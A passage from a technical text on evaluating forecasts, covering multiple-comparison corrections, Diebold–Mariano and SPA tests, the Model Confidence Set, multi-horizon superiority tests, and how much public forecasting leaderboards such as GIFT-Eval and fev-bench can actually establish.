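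They measured the protection by simulating regressions with four useless predictors. In sample, one such model has a 5% chance of beating the benchmark by a certain margin. Out of sample, a researcher would have to try all 4,845 combinations of four predictors from a pool of 20 to have the same chance of beating it by that margin.

Hansen and Timmermann acknowledge that the protection has limits. The Clark–West adjustment removes much of it by offsetting the larger model's disadvantage. Searching over split dates can raise a 5% false rejection rate to more than 20%. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results, because good forecasts are more likely to be due to chance when the model fits poorly in sample.

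Clark and McCracken think the strongest argument for out-of-sample tests is that a sequence of forecasts can reveal a change in a relationship that a full-sample test may miss. Diebold largely accepts this use, and says in the published version of his paper (2015) that out-of-sample comparisons remain useful for learning how models performed in particular historical episodes.

Diebold's objection is strongest for a comparison of two regressions that a researcher can estimate on the full sample. It does not apply to surveys, whose forecasts come without a model, or to proprietary models that outsiders cannot inspect. An F-test is also impossible for a pretrained model that nobody has fitted to the series. The Diebold–Mariano test can still be used in these cases because it requires only the forecast errors, which are often the only evidence available.

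## Testing several horizons and many models at once

The interval and the tests for a single ratio assume that the evaluator chose one model and one horizon before seeing any errors. Many published tables contain dozens of ratios, and readers naturally look for the lowest, which is usually low partly by chance.

Suppose that 20 models are exactly as accurate as the benchmark in the long run. With 100 forecasts and a correlation of 0.9 between each model's errors and the benchmark's, the log of each ratio has a standard error of 0.044. If the ratios are independent of each other, the lowest will on average be about 1.87 standard errors below its long-run value:

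$$e^{-1.87\times 0.044} = 0.92$$

A researcher who reported only this model would appear to have cut the error by 8%. With 100 such models, the lowest ratio would be about 0.90.

Ratios in the same table are correlated because they share a denominator, the benchmark's RMSPE. If the benchmark forecasts unusually badly over the sample, every ratio falls. When all pairs of log ratios have the same correlation ρ, the 1.87 in the formula is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The table shows the effect for 20 models with one-sided tests.

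| Correlation between log ratios | Average lowest ratio | Chance that at least one model is significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 14% |

Comparing models with the same benchmark gives their results a correlation of 0.5, if the mean squared errors of all 21 methods are equally variable and equally correlated with one another. The results of 20 versions of the same neural network would be much more highly correlated. This makes it less likely that any version will beat the benchmark by chance, but when one does, most of the others will too. If 15 of 20 similar models beat the benchmark, that is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks.

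White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares this kind of search to a newsletter fraud. The sender tells half the recipients that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then writes again only to those who received the correct prediction. If the sender starts with 6,400 people, 100 of them will receive six correct predictions in a row. Forecasters find this problem hard to avoid because they usually have only one history of each series, so they use the same data to choose a model and to judge it.

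The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 models, a 5% level becomes 0.25%, and the lowest ratio has to be below about 0.88 instead of 0.93. The correction is valid whatever the correlation between the models, but it is unnecessarily strict when they are similar. Holm's version is slightly less strict because it multiplies only the smallest p-value by the full number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

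### Uniform and average superiority across horizons

A comparison of two methods has the same problem if it covers many horizons. Quaedvlieg (2021), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, gives an example from the US series that Marcellino and colleagues used to compare direct and iterated forecasts. For the earnings of production workers, most of the 23 Diebold–Mariano statistics, at horizons from two to 24 months, favored the direct method. But only six were significant, and six of the others favored the iterated method. Such mixed results make it hard to tell whether either method is better.

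Quaedvlieg's solution is to test all the horizons together. Let μ with subscript h be the expected loss differential at horizon h, which is positive if the model is more accurate than the benchmark. The model has uniform superior predictive ability if it is better at every horizon:

$$\min_h \mu_h > 0$$

It has average superior predictive ability if it is better on a weighted average of the horizons, with weights w that add up to one:

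$$\sum_h w_h\,\mu_h > 0$$

Uniform superiority implies average superiority, but a model can be better on average and still be worse at some horizons.

The result can depend on how the horizons are weighted. Suppose the benchmark's mean squared error is 1 at one month and 4 at twelve, and the model's relative RMSPE is 0.90 at one month and 1.03 at twelve. The loss differentials are 0.19 and −0.24, so with equal weights the model is worse on average. If the evaluator first divides each differential by the benchmark's mean squared error at that horizon, they become 0.19 and −0.06, and the model is better on average. Quaedvlieg uses equal weights but recommends weighting each horizon inversely to the scale of its errors when that scale differs greatly between horizons.

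The statistic for uniform superiority is the smallest of the single-horizon Diebold–Mariano statistics. The one for average superiority is an ordinary Diebold–Mariano statistic, calculated from the weighted average of the loss differentials at each origin:

$$t_{\text{uniform}} = \min_h \text{DM}_h, \qquad t_{\text{average}} = \frac{\bar{d}_w}{\text{SE}(\bar{d}_w)}$$

Quaedvlieg obtained critical values from a bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the original one. The bootstrap draws short blocks of consecutive forecast origins to preserve correlation over time, and keeps all horizons from an origin together to preserve correlation between horizons. As with the Giacomini–White test, the theory does not allow expanding estimation windows.

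Single-horizon tests gave erratic results on the 170 series. With four lags, they favored the iterated method for almost 50% of series at 19 months but only about 30% at 20 months. The share of series for which the iterated method was significantly better on average was more stable, between 50% and 70%. The uniform test favored the iterated method for about 20% of series when it covered all horizons up to 24 months.

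### Why the uniform test rejected too often

*Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited* (Monschang, Trede and Wilfling, 2023) showed that the uniform test's critical values are wrong. The bootstrap calculates them as if the two methods were equally accurate at every horizon. In that case, the smallest of many statistics is usually negative, so the critical value is low and can be below zero.

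But the null hypothesis is only that the model fails to beat the benchmark at one or more horizons, so it also includes the case where the model ties with the benchmark at one horizon and is far better at all the others. The smallest statistic then almost always comes from the tied horizon, where it follows a standard normal distribution. Comparing it with a low or negative critical value leads to far too many rejections.

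The size of the error is easy to calculate if the statistics at H horizons are independent. A critical value c that all H of them exceed together with a probability of 5% is one that a single statistic exceeds with probability

$$0.05^{1/H}$$

When a model ties at one horizon, the false rejection rate is 22% for two horizons, 55% for five and 74% for ten. Real loss differentials are positively correlated across horizons, which lowers these rates. However, Monschang and colleagues simulated correlated horizons and still found mostly severe errors, which grew as they added horizons. The rate was correct only when the two methods tied at every horizon.

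Their correction is to compare the smallest statistic with the usual one-sided critical value of 1.645. The evaluator can then claim uniform superiority only if the model is significantly better at every horizon separately. The evaluator doesn't need to adjust for the number of tests, because the model has to pass all of them and one lucky result is not enough.

The corrected test keeps the false rejection rate at or below 5%, but it makes the claim hard to establish. Suppose the model is better at five horizons and each Diebold–Mariano statistic averages 2. Each single-horizon test succeeds 64% of the time. If the statistics are independent, all five tests succeed only 11% of the time.

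Monschang and colleagues repeated the comparison of direct and iterated forecasts for four series that Quaedvlieg had discussed individually.

| Series | Uniform test with bootstrap critical values | With the critical value of 1.645 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory-to-sales ratio | Iterated better for every range of horizons | Significant only at two months alone |
| Six-month interest rate | Iterated better for every range of horizons | Significant only at two months alone |
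| Employment | Iterated better for ranges reaching long horizons | Not significant, and the smallest statistic is negative |
| Bond yield | Direct better for ranges reaching three months or more | Not significant for any range |

For employment, the negative statistic means the direct forecasts had the smaller error at one or more horizons. Under the original test, the iterated method still counted as better at every horizon, because the critical value was even lower than the statistic.

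The correction removes the evidence that one method is better at every horizon for these series, but it does not show that the two are equally good. For employment, the iterated method was significantly better in single-horizon tests at 13 consecutive horizons, starting at ten months. The objection does not apply to the average test, which concerns only one quantity, so the finding that iterated forecasts are usually better on average still holds.

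Monschang and colleagues also sketch a less strict definition that needs no weights. It sorts each method's expected losses from smallest to largest and compares the running totals. Suppose the benchmark's expected losses at three horizons are 1.0, 2.0 and 4.0, and the model's are 0.8, 2.1 and 3.9. The model is worse at the second horizon, but its running totals of 0.8, 2.9 and 6.8 are below the benchmark's 1.0, 3.0 and 7.0, so it counts as superior. Monschang and colleagues left developing a test for this definition to future research.

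### Finding out which horizons improved

Many users want to know at which horizons a model is better, rather than whether it is better at all of them. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits this purpose. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. The q-value for each test is the smallest of these products at its own rank or any later rank.

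In this made-up example with 12 horizons, the other five p-values are above 0.10.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.045 |
| q-value (p × 12 / rank) | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.077 |

Seven horizons are significant at the 5% level without a correction, five after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and two after Bonferroni's. More horizons remain significant under Benjamini–Hochberg because it allows a small share of the significant results to be false positives, while Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of even one.

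In *Probabilistic Seasonality*, Saad and Walker (2026) used this procedure to compare two methods at horizons from one to 12 months. AutoGP, their own method, learns from the data whether and how a series is seasonal. X-13ARIMA-SEATS (X-13), the program that most statistical agencies use for seasonal adjustment, assumes more of the seasonal structure in advance. Saad and Walker simulated 200 series for each of three lengths of history, then compared the methods' squared errors at each horizon. The table gives the number of horizons with a q-value below 0.05.

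| Forecast target | Months of history | AutoGP better | X-13 better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The series itself | 36 | 11 | 0 |
| The series itself | 72 | 6 | At most 1 |
| The series itself | 144 | 12 | 0 |
| Its seasonal component | 36 | 4 | 6 |
| Its seasonal component | 72 | 2 | 10 |
| Its seasonal component | 144 | 10 | 0 |

These counts are more useful than a single verdict across horizons. With 36 months of history, for example, neither method forecast the seasonal component better at every horizon, but each was significantly better at some. The correction covers only 12 horizons at a time, and the simulation included 108 such tests in nine groups, so a few isolated results could still be false.

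Saad and Walker could detect small differences because they had 200 independent histories. They also forecast eight real US series from 23 origins each. AutoGP's RMSPE ranged from 0.79 to 1.01 times X-13's, and most of the individual improvements were not significant.

### White's Reality Check

When the search covers many models, an evaluator can test whether the best of them beats the benchmark while allowing for the search. White called this the Reality Check. Its null hypothesis is that none of the K models has a lower expected loss than the benchmark:

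$$\max_{k=1,\dots,K} \mu_k \le 0$$

With P forecasts, the bootstrap version has five steps.

1. For each model, average the loss differentials over all origins.
2. Multiply the largest average by √P. This is the test statistic.
3. Draw a new sample of origins in blocks of random length, using the same origins for every model.
4. Subtract each model's original average from its new one, take the largest difference, and multiply it by √P.
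5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of these values that exceed the test statistic.

Because every model gets the same resampled origins, the bootstrap preserves the correlation between models. Adding a near copy of an existing model therefore barely changes the p-value, whereas under Bonferroni's correction it would count as another full test. The bootstrap does not require re-estimating any model, so the test is practical for large searches.

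The test produces a single p-value for the whole search. A low p-value is evidence that at least one model is better than the benchmark, but it does not identify every model that is. The test requires the loss differentials for every model in the search, including the abandoned ones. White notes that accounting for other researchers' searches would require their results too.

The main weakness comes from step 4, which treats every model as exactly as accurate as the benchmark. Luck is most likely to produce an apparent winner when this is true, so the test is too strict if many of the models are much worse.

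Suppose that one model's average loss differential is three times its standard error, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.001. The researcher then adds a second model that is much worse than the benchmark and whose average differential has a standard error five times as large. If the two differentials are independent, the Reality Check's p-value rises to 0.28. This happens because the bootstrap does not account for how badly the second model did, and that model's noise often produces a larger average than the first model achieved.

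### Hansen's test of superior predictive ability

In 2005, Peter Hansen made two changes to the Reality Check. The null hypothesis is the same, but the test of superior predictive ability (SPA) divides each average loss differential by its standard error before taking the largest:

$$T = \max\left(0,\ \max_k \frac{\bar{d}_k}{\text{SE}(\bar{d}_k)}\right)$$

This prevents a noisy model from dominating the comparison.

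The other change is that the bootstrap no longer treats a poor model as equal to the benchmark if the model's standardized average is below −√(2 ln ln P), which is about −1.7 for 100 forecasts. The model keeps its negative average, so it is unlikely to have the largest value in a resample. In the example, the second model would have almost no effect, and the p-value would return to about 0.001.

The cutoff is a convention valid in large samples, so Hansen also proposed a lower and an upper p-value. The upper p-value assumes that every model is as accurate as the benchmark, as White did. The lower p-value assumes that every model that did worse than the benchmark in the test really is that much worse. A wide gap between them means the result depends on how the test treats the poor models.

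The SPA test still produces only one result for the whole list, and it cannot account for models missing from it. It also does not remove the disadvantage that estimation error gives the larger of two nested models.

### The Model Confidence Set

The Model Confidence Set, which Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason introduced in 2011, narrows a list of models to a set that contains the best one with a chosen level of confidence, such as 90%. It does not need a benchmark, but one can be on the list like any other model.

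The procedure starts with all the models and tests the null hypothesis that they have equal expected loss. A common test statistic is the largest absolute Diebold–Mariano statistic among all pairs of models, and a bootstrap like White's estimates its distribution. If the test rejects equality, the evaluator removes the worst model and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. The remaining models form the set. Each model also gets a p-value, which shows the confidence level at which it would drop out.

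A small set means the data can separate the models, while a large one often means only that there were too few forecasts to do so. Even a poor model stays in the set when the evidence is weak, so membership is not evidence that a model is good.

Quaedvlieg extended the procedure to several horizons. In simulations with ten models, using five horizons instead of one helped remove inferior models far more than increasing the number of forecasts from 250 to 1,000 did. But the simulated differences between models grew with the horizon, so the gain may be smaller with real data. The version for average superiority is the safer choice, because the version for uniform superiority relies on the critical values that Monschang and colleagues criticized.

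### False successes in a simulation

Gogas measured how often different reporting rules lead to a false claim of success. The simulation used 100 data sets for each of four kinds of data. Each data set had 300 months of a target and five predictors, and the last 60 months were the test period. The forecasts were for one month ahead.

In two of the four designs, the target was a random walk, so every success was false. The predictors were unrelated stationary series in one of these designs and independent random walks in the other. In the remaining two designs, one predictor explained part of the variance of next month's change, 5% in one design and 30% in the other. A model that captured the signal perfectly would have a relative RMSPE against the random walk of 0.97 in the 5% design and 0.84 in the 30% design.

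The software trained ten models on each data set. It also selected one of them by cross-validation, which fits each model to earlier parts of the training period and scores it on later parts. The table shows the percentage of data sets that counted as a success under each rule.

| Rule | Random walk, unrelated predictors | Random walk, random walk predictors | Weak signal (5%) | Strong signal (30%) |
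|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten on the test data beats the benchmark | 32 | 32 | 49 | 87 |
| Model selected beforehand beats the benchmark | 25 | 21 | 41 | 81 |
| Model selected beforehand passes the Diebold–Mariano test | 0 | 1 | 5 | 36 |
| Model selected beforehand passes the Clark–West test | 7 | 13 | 23 | 85 |
| SPA test on all ten models | 1 | 5 | 9 | 43 |
| Reality Check on all ten models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

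Choosing the best model on the test data led to a false success in 32% of the random walk data sets. Of the models selected beforehand, 21% to 25% still beat the benchmark by chance. Using the Diebold–Mariano test reduced false successes to between 0% and 1%.

If ten equally accurate models had independent results, the best would beat the benchmark almost every time. The actual rate was only 32% because estimation error made most models worse than the random walk, and because their results were correlated. This also explains why the Diebold–Mariano test produced fewer false successes than its nominal 5% level implies.

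The protection greatly reduces power. The rule that required a significant Diebold–Mariano test detected the strong signal in only 36% of data sets and the weak one in 5%. The approximate formula for the standard error of a ratio implies that a model that captured all of the strong signal would pass about 70% of the time with 60 forecasts. The selected models probably captured only part of it. Even a model that captured all of the weak signal would need about 600 monthly forecasts, or 50 years, to pass 80% of the time.

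The Clark–West test detected the strong signal in 85% of data sets, but a model can pass it without having the smaller error. When the predictors were random walks, the test gave false positives in 13% of data sets, clearly more than its nominal 5%. Gogas's software therefore reports it only as supporting evidence.

The SPA test was the most powerful of the rules that kept false successes at or below 5%. The Reality Check never rejected, even with the strong signal, which is expected when the list includes poor models.

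The simulation also revealed a programming error. When no model beat the benchmark, the SPA statistic was zero and the p-value should have been one. An earlier version of the software counted only bootstrap values strictly above zero, so it reported a p-value close to zero. As a result, it reported a success in 22% of data sets in one random walk design and 32% in the other. Previous checks against other software missed the error because they used only cases in which at least one model beat the benchmark. Running a test on data with nothing to predict is an easy way to catch such mistakes.

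### The same rules on real series

Gogas then applied the rules to the 59 monthly M4 series, which had a median of 62 test months. The table shows the percentage of series with each result when the models forecast levels.

| Result | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten on the test data beats the benchmark | 78 | 83 | 85 | 68 |
| Model selected beforehand beats the benchmark | 69 | 69 | 61 | 36 |
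| Its advantage is significant at 5% | 44 | 47 | 39 | 8 |
| Its advantage is significant after Holm's correction | 39 | 37 | 27 | 5 |
| It is significantly worse than the benchmark | 5 | 7 | 8 | 17 |
| SPA test on all ten models rejects at 5% | 47 | 56 | 51 | 29 |
| Reality Check on all ten models rejects at 5% | 20 | 17 | 14 | 3 |

Many of these series are predictable, so a success here may be real. But the gap between the first two rows widens from 9 percentage points at one month to 32 at 12 months. At 12 months, a forecaster who chose the best model on the test data would report an improvement for about two thirds of the series, while one who chose in advance would have achieved an improvement for about a third.

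At 12 months, the SPA test rejected the null hypothesis for 29% of series, although the preselected model was significantly better for only 8%. So for some series, at least one of the ten models was probably better than the benchmark, but cross-validation did not select it. The SPA result would not have helped the forecaster find that model beforehand.

The significance results at 12 months are also less reliable than those at one month. In the worst case of overlapping forecasts, 62 monthly origins contain about as much information as eight independent forecasts. The 90% Model Confidence Sets were correspondingly wide, keeping an average of 4.6 of the ten models at one month and 3.9 at 12 months.

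Changing the forecast target improved the results more than changing the test did. When the models forecast the change in each series instead of its level, the preselected model beat the benchmark for 86% of series at one month and 41% at 12 months. The improvement was significant for 51% at one month and 15% at 12 months.

The US unemployment rate, used earlier to compare benchmarks, shows the effect of correcting for a search across models. At 12 months, gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, had an RMSPE of 1.614 percentage points, 19% below the random walk's 2.000. This would be impressive if it were the only model compared, but it was the best of ten. After correcting for this search, the SPA test gave a p-value of 0.12 and the Reality Check gave 0.66. All ten models stayed in the Model Confidence Set.

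A forecaster would also not have used gradient boosting, because cross-validation on data up to early 2010 had selected a linear regression. That regression's error at 12 months was 16% larger than the random walk's. The models selected for the other three horizons were worse than the random walk too, by 9% to 35%.

One episode may explain much of gradient boosting's advantage. In April 2020, the random walk model predicted that unemployment would still be 14.8% a year later, but the rate fell quickly. Forecasts from decision trees stay close to the range of the training data, which contained no rate that high, so they could not make the same error. If this episode does explain much of the advantage, the result depends on a single extreme event and is weak evidence about ordinary years. Gogas treats the idea that tree-based models forecast unemployment better at long horizons as a hypothesis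 to test on new data.

A p-value of 0.12 is not evidence that gradient boosting is no better than the random walk. This matters most to a reader deciding whether to believe a published claim of a 19% improvement.

A significant SPA test accounts only for the models included in it. Gogas points out that it does not correct for earlier runs with other data, targets or settings. A researcher who tried the same ten models with 20 different settings has in effect compared 200 models, and a test on the last ten will give a p-value that is too low. Readers can allow for this only if the researcher reports the whole search.

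## Averaging over many series and ranking on public leaderboards

To show that one forecasting model is generally better than another, an evaluator needs results from many series and has to combine the relative RMSPEs into one score. Different ways of combining them can rank different models first.

### Why ratios need a geometric mean

Suppose model A's RMSPE is half model B's on one series and twice model B's on another. With B as the benchmark, A's ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so A looks 25% worse than B. With A as the benchmark, B's ratios are 2 and 0.5, so B looks 25% worse than A.

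The contradiction arises because the arithmetic mean counts halving an error as a gain of 0.5 but doubling it as a loss of 1. The geometric mean gives the two changes equal weight. For m series with ratios r, it is

$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} r_i\right)^{1/m} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln r_i\right)$$

In the example it equals one whichever model is the benchmark.

The arithmetic mean's bias grows with the spread of the ratios. If their logarithms are normally distributed around zero, the arithmetic mean is 1.005 when the standard deviation is 0.1 and 1.13 when it is 0.5. The choice of average therefore matters little for macroeconomic ratios that are all close to one, but a lot for a collection of very different series.

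Davydenko and Fildes (2013) show in *Measuring forecasting accuracy* that the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) has the same bias when averaged across series, because the result is also an arithmetic mean of ratios. A score above one is therefore not always evidence that the naive forecast was better on average.

### The average relative error

Davydenko and Fildes propose a geometric mean that weights each series by its number of forecasts, n:

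$$\text{average relative error} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_i n_i \ln r_i}{\sum_i n_i}\right)$$

The formula uses ratios of mean absolute errors, but it works equally well with relative RMSPEs. Suppose a model has a ratio of 0.8 on a series with 40 forecasts and 1.5 on a series with ten. The geometric mean weighted by number of forecasts is 0.91, while equal weights would give 1.10. The choice depends on whether the question is about the typical forecast, which suits weighting by number of forecasts, or the typical series, which suits equal weights.

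They tested the measure on 412 products from a European maker of household goods. The company's managers had adjusted 4,779 of the monthly sales forecasts its software produced.

| Measure | Software's forecasts | Adjusted forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute percentage error | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| Median absolute percentage error | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Average relative absolute error | 1.00 | 0.90 |

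The two percentage measures give contradictory results. An ordinary error in a month with very low sales can be several hundred percent of actual sales, which inflates the mean. The median ignores the size of all large errors. The average relative error avoids both problems and indicates that the adjustments reduced the error by about 10%. Downward adjustments reduced it by 29% and upward ones by only 4%.

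The geometric mean is much less sensitive than the arithmetic mean to a benchmark error close to zero, but more sensitive to a model error close to zero. Suppose the model and the benchmark have equal errors on nine of ten series, giving ratios of one. If the tenth series has a ratio of 1,000, the arithmetic mean is about 101 and the geometric mean is 2.0. If the tenth has a ratio of 0.001, the arithmetic mean is 0.90 and the geometric mean is 0.50.

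Davydenko and Fildes therefore recommend removing the 5% of series with the highest values of n ln r and the 5% with the lowest. These values are roughly symmetric, so removing both ends adds little bias. In the product data, trimming changed the result only from 0.90 to 0.89. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, add that any trim between 2% and 10% works reasonably well. An error of exactly zero makes the logarithm undefined, so the evaluator has to leave that series out and should report how many were excluded for this reason.

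The measure can also mislead when each series has very few forecasts. In one of their examples, two methods have the same error variance, but one makes mostly small errors and a few very large ones. That method's relative RMSPE is one, yet the geometric mean of the ratios of single errors is 0.69. In their experiments with absolute errors, this bias was negligible once each series had more than about five forecasts. Relative RMSPEs probably need more forecasts per series, because squaring gives the rare large errors extra weight.

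### How leaderboards score pretrained models

Developers of pretrained forecasting models often cite their position on a public leaderboard. GIFT-Eval, the leaderboard with the most entries, tests every model on 97 configurations, each with one dataset, sampling frequency and horizon. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) introduced fev-bench, which has 100 tasks from fields such as energy, retail and health.

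Both leaderboards compare each entry with a seasonal naive forecast, starting from MASE. For a single series, dividing the model's MASE by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE cancels the denominator, which is computed from the training data. The result is a relative error like the relative RMSPE, but with absolute errors instead of squared ones. fev-bench also scores quantile forecasts, which describe a range of outcomes.

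Let E with subscripts r and j be model j's error on task r, and let β stand for the seasonal naive forecast. With R tasks, fev-bench's skill score is

$$S_j = 1-\exp\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\ln\frac{E_{rj}}{E_{r\beta}}\right)$$

which is one minus the geometric mean of the relative errors. It subtracts the ratio itself, not its square, so a score of 30% means a typical error 30% below the seasonal naive forecast's. Before averaging, fev-bench replaces any ratio below 0.01 with 0.01 and any ratio above 100 with 100. In the example with one ratio of 0.001, this would raise the geometric mean from 0.50 to 0.63.

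The other main score is the win rate, the chance that a model has a smaller error than a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. A tie counts as half a win. Many leaderboards instead report the mean rank, which is a model's average position across tasks. With M models and no missing results, the two are equivalent:

$$\text{win rate}_j = 1-\frac{\text{mean rank}_j-1}{M-1}$$

Among 21 models, for example, a win rate of 87.2% means a mean rank of 3.56. Shchur and colleagues also prove that Elo ratings, which estimate each model's strength from its wins and losses, put models in the same order as win rate and mean rank when every model has a result for every task.

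The skill score can rank the models differently because it accounts for the size of each win. These are some of the original fev-bench results for point forecasts.

| Model | Win rate | Skill score | Relative error (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 87.2% | 35.5% | 0.645 |
| TiRex | 77.0% | 30.0% | 0.700 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 76.1% | 30.2% | 0.698 |
| TabPFN-TS | 63.9% | 29.8% | 0.702 |
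| Ensemble of statistical methods | 47.7% | 16.4% | 0.836 |
| Seasonal naive | 20.0% | 0.0% | 1.000 |
| Random walk | 18.2% | −16.7% | 1.167 |

TiRex and TabPFN-TS, both pretrained models, have almost the same relative error, but their win rates differ by 13 percentage points. TabPFN-TS probably won less often but by larger margins. Unlike TiRex, it can use information known in advance, such as planned promotions, which greatly improved its quantile forecasts on the tasks that provide it. A retailer with a promotions calendar would learn more from the results on those tasks than from either overall score.

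Shchur and colleagues use a bootstrap to show how much a comparison depends on the choice of tasks. They draw 100 tasks at random with replacement, recalculate the win rate and skill score for each pair of models, and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. For quantile forecasts, the intervals showed a clear lead for Chronos-2 but no clear difference between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5.

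This bootstrap treats the tasks as independent, which they are not. Fifteen of the 100 come from one collection of cloud-computing data, and several datasets appear at more than one sampling frequency. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

### The smallest difference a leaderboard can detect

Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, calculated how far apart two entries have to be before a leaderboard's data can reliably separate them. They define the smallest detectable difference as the true difference that a test at the 5% level would find 80% of the time:

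$$D = (t_{0.975} + t_{0.80}) \times \text{SE}$$

Here SE is the standard error of the average difference between the entries, and the two t values are percentiles of a t distribution. The two t values add up to about 3.0 for GIFT-Eval.

The standard error depends on how many independent sources of data there are. GIFT-Eval's 97 configurations come from only 28 datasets, and four of those datasets supply eight configurations each. A model that suits a dataset at one horizon often suits it at the others. If the differences between two entries have a correlation of ρ within a dataset, k configurations are worth

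$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At 0.14, the median correlation that Sikder and Pillutla found, eight configurations are worth about four. At 0.5, near the top of the range, they are worth fewer than two.

Sikder and Pillutla therefore group the configurations by dataset when they estimate the standard error. When they resampled GIFT-Eval's results so that no true difference remained, their test had a false positive rate of 5.2%, close to the intended 5%. In simulations with correlated configurations, a bootstrap that treated each configuration as independent had a false positive rate of 10% to 35%.

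On September 7, 2026, the smallest detectable difference in GIFT-Eval's top ten was 6.8 rank places, while the median gap between neighbors was 0.91 and the whole top ten spanned 11.0. Of the nine neighboring pairs, only ninth and tenth place differed significantly, and none did after Holm's correction for multiple tests.

More data would help only slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of datasets. Fourth and fifth place were 0.91 places apart, with a standard error of 2.24. The sum of the t values would fall to 2.80 with many datasets, so separating this pair would take

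$$\left(\frac{2.80\times 2.24}{0.91}\right)^2 \approx 48$$

times as many datasets, or more than 1,300.

### Results on six leaderboards

Sikder and Pillutla ran the same analysis on five other leaderboards. The ratio in the table is the smallest detectable difference divided by the median gap between neighbors in the top ten, so a value above one means the typical gap is too small to detect.

| Leaderboard | Entries | Independent sources | Ratio | Neighboring pairs separated, of 9 |
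|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 128 | 28 datasets | 7.5 | 1 |
| fev-bench | 40 | 39 families of datasets | 3.6 | 0 |
| fev-bench-mini | 40 | 15 families of datasets | 7.0 | 1 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | 21 | 19 sources | 19 | 0 |
| TIME | 43 | 39 datasets | 11 | 0 |
| BOOM | 23 | 2,554 series | 0.63 | 9 |
| BOOM, grouped by domain | 23 | 23 groups | 2.04 | 5 |

BOOM, which consists of monitoring data from cloud software, is the only leaderboard on which the whole top ten can be separated. This result assumes that all 2,554 series are independent, which is doubtful for similar systems observed at the same time. When Sikder and Pillutla grouped the series into 23 domains, only five of the nine pairs differed significantly. The true number is probably between five and nine. Even a reliable ranking on BOOM applies only to this kind of data, so the best model for server traffic may not be the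 best for retail sales.

Sikder and Pillutla also give results for geometric means, which are easier to relate to forecast errors than rank places are. On this scale, the smallest detectable difference was about 5% of the error on GIFT-Eval, 3% on fev-bench and 2.4% on TIME. The typical gaps between models in adjacent places were about 0.5%, 0.8% and 0.2%, respectively. If one model's error is 2% below another's, the difference could easily go undetected on all three leaderboards.

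These percentages are rough because the test is unreliable for geometric means. On GIFT-Eval, its false-positive rate was about 16%. Relative errors, unlike ranks, don't limit how much one dataset can affect the result, and in 28 of the 45 pairs in the top ten, a single dataset accounted for more than half of the estimated variance. Sikder and Pillutla found that a signed-rank test, which counts each dataset once, had a false-positive rate of only 5.6%. After Holm's correction, it found no significant difference between any neighboring pair.

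The choice of score also changes which entries could plausibly be the best. By mean rank, only three GIFT-Eval entries remained candidates: the leader and two that did not differ significantly from it. By geometric mean, the signed-rank test left 16, including TimesFM-3, whose weights anyone can download. The top ten entries in the displayed ranking all select or combine several forecasters for each series, and nine of them are listed without code for reproducing the results. A company that needs a model it can run itself could reasonably choose TimesFM-3, although the lack of a significant difference does not prove that it is as accurate as the leader.

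Leaderboards also omit settings that affect the errors, such as the length of history a model receives before it forecasts. When Sikder and Pillutla shortened this history to 512 time steps on 70 configurations, the error of TimesFM-2.5 and of Toto, another pretrained model, rose by 15.3%, with intervals of roughly 4% to 30%. By comparison, the errors of the top ten entries differed by at most 11.8% on the same configurations. Adding more datasets would not remove this problem, because the setting affects a model's results on all of them.

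Leaderboards with fixed test data are also limited because those data can leak into training. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rule out leakage in *LiveHouse-TS* by scoring forecasts made before the outcomes exist. They report that the order of models changed dramatically from earlier leaderboards, but they use only 17 datasets, so some of the change may be due to chance.

### How a new entry can reverse two others

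A model's mean rank depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. In this made-up example, the numbers are errors relative to a seasonal naive forecast, and model C is added after A and B.

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Mean rank before C arrives | 1.4 | 1.6 | – |
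| Mean rank after C arrives | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Geometric mean | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Model A leads at first because it beats model B on three of five tasks. Model C then joins the leaderboard and beats A on the other two tasks but never beats B, so A's mean rank gets worse while B's stays the same. B takes the lead, although neither A's nor B's forecasts have changed.

When a new model joins the leaderboard, each existing model's mean rank increases by the share of tasks on which the new model beats it. Two existing models switch order if the new model beats the higher-placed one on a larger share of tasks than the other, and the difference in shares exceeds the gap between their mean ranks. Without ties, one new model can change that gap by at most one, so only models with mean ranks less than one apart can switch. On GIFT-Eval, most neighboring models in the top ten were that close.

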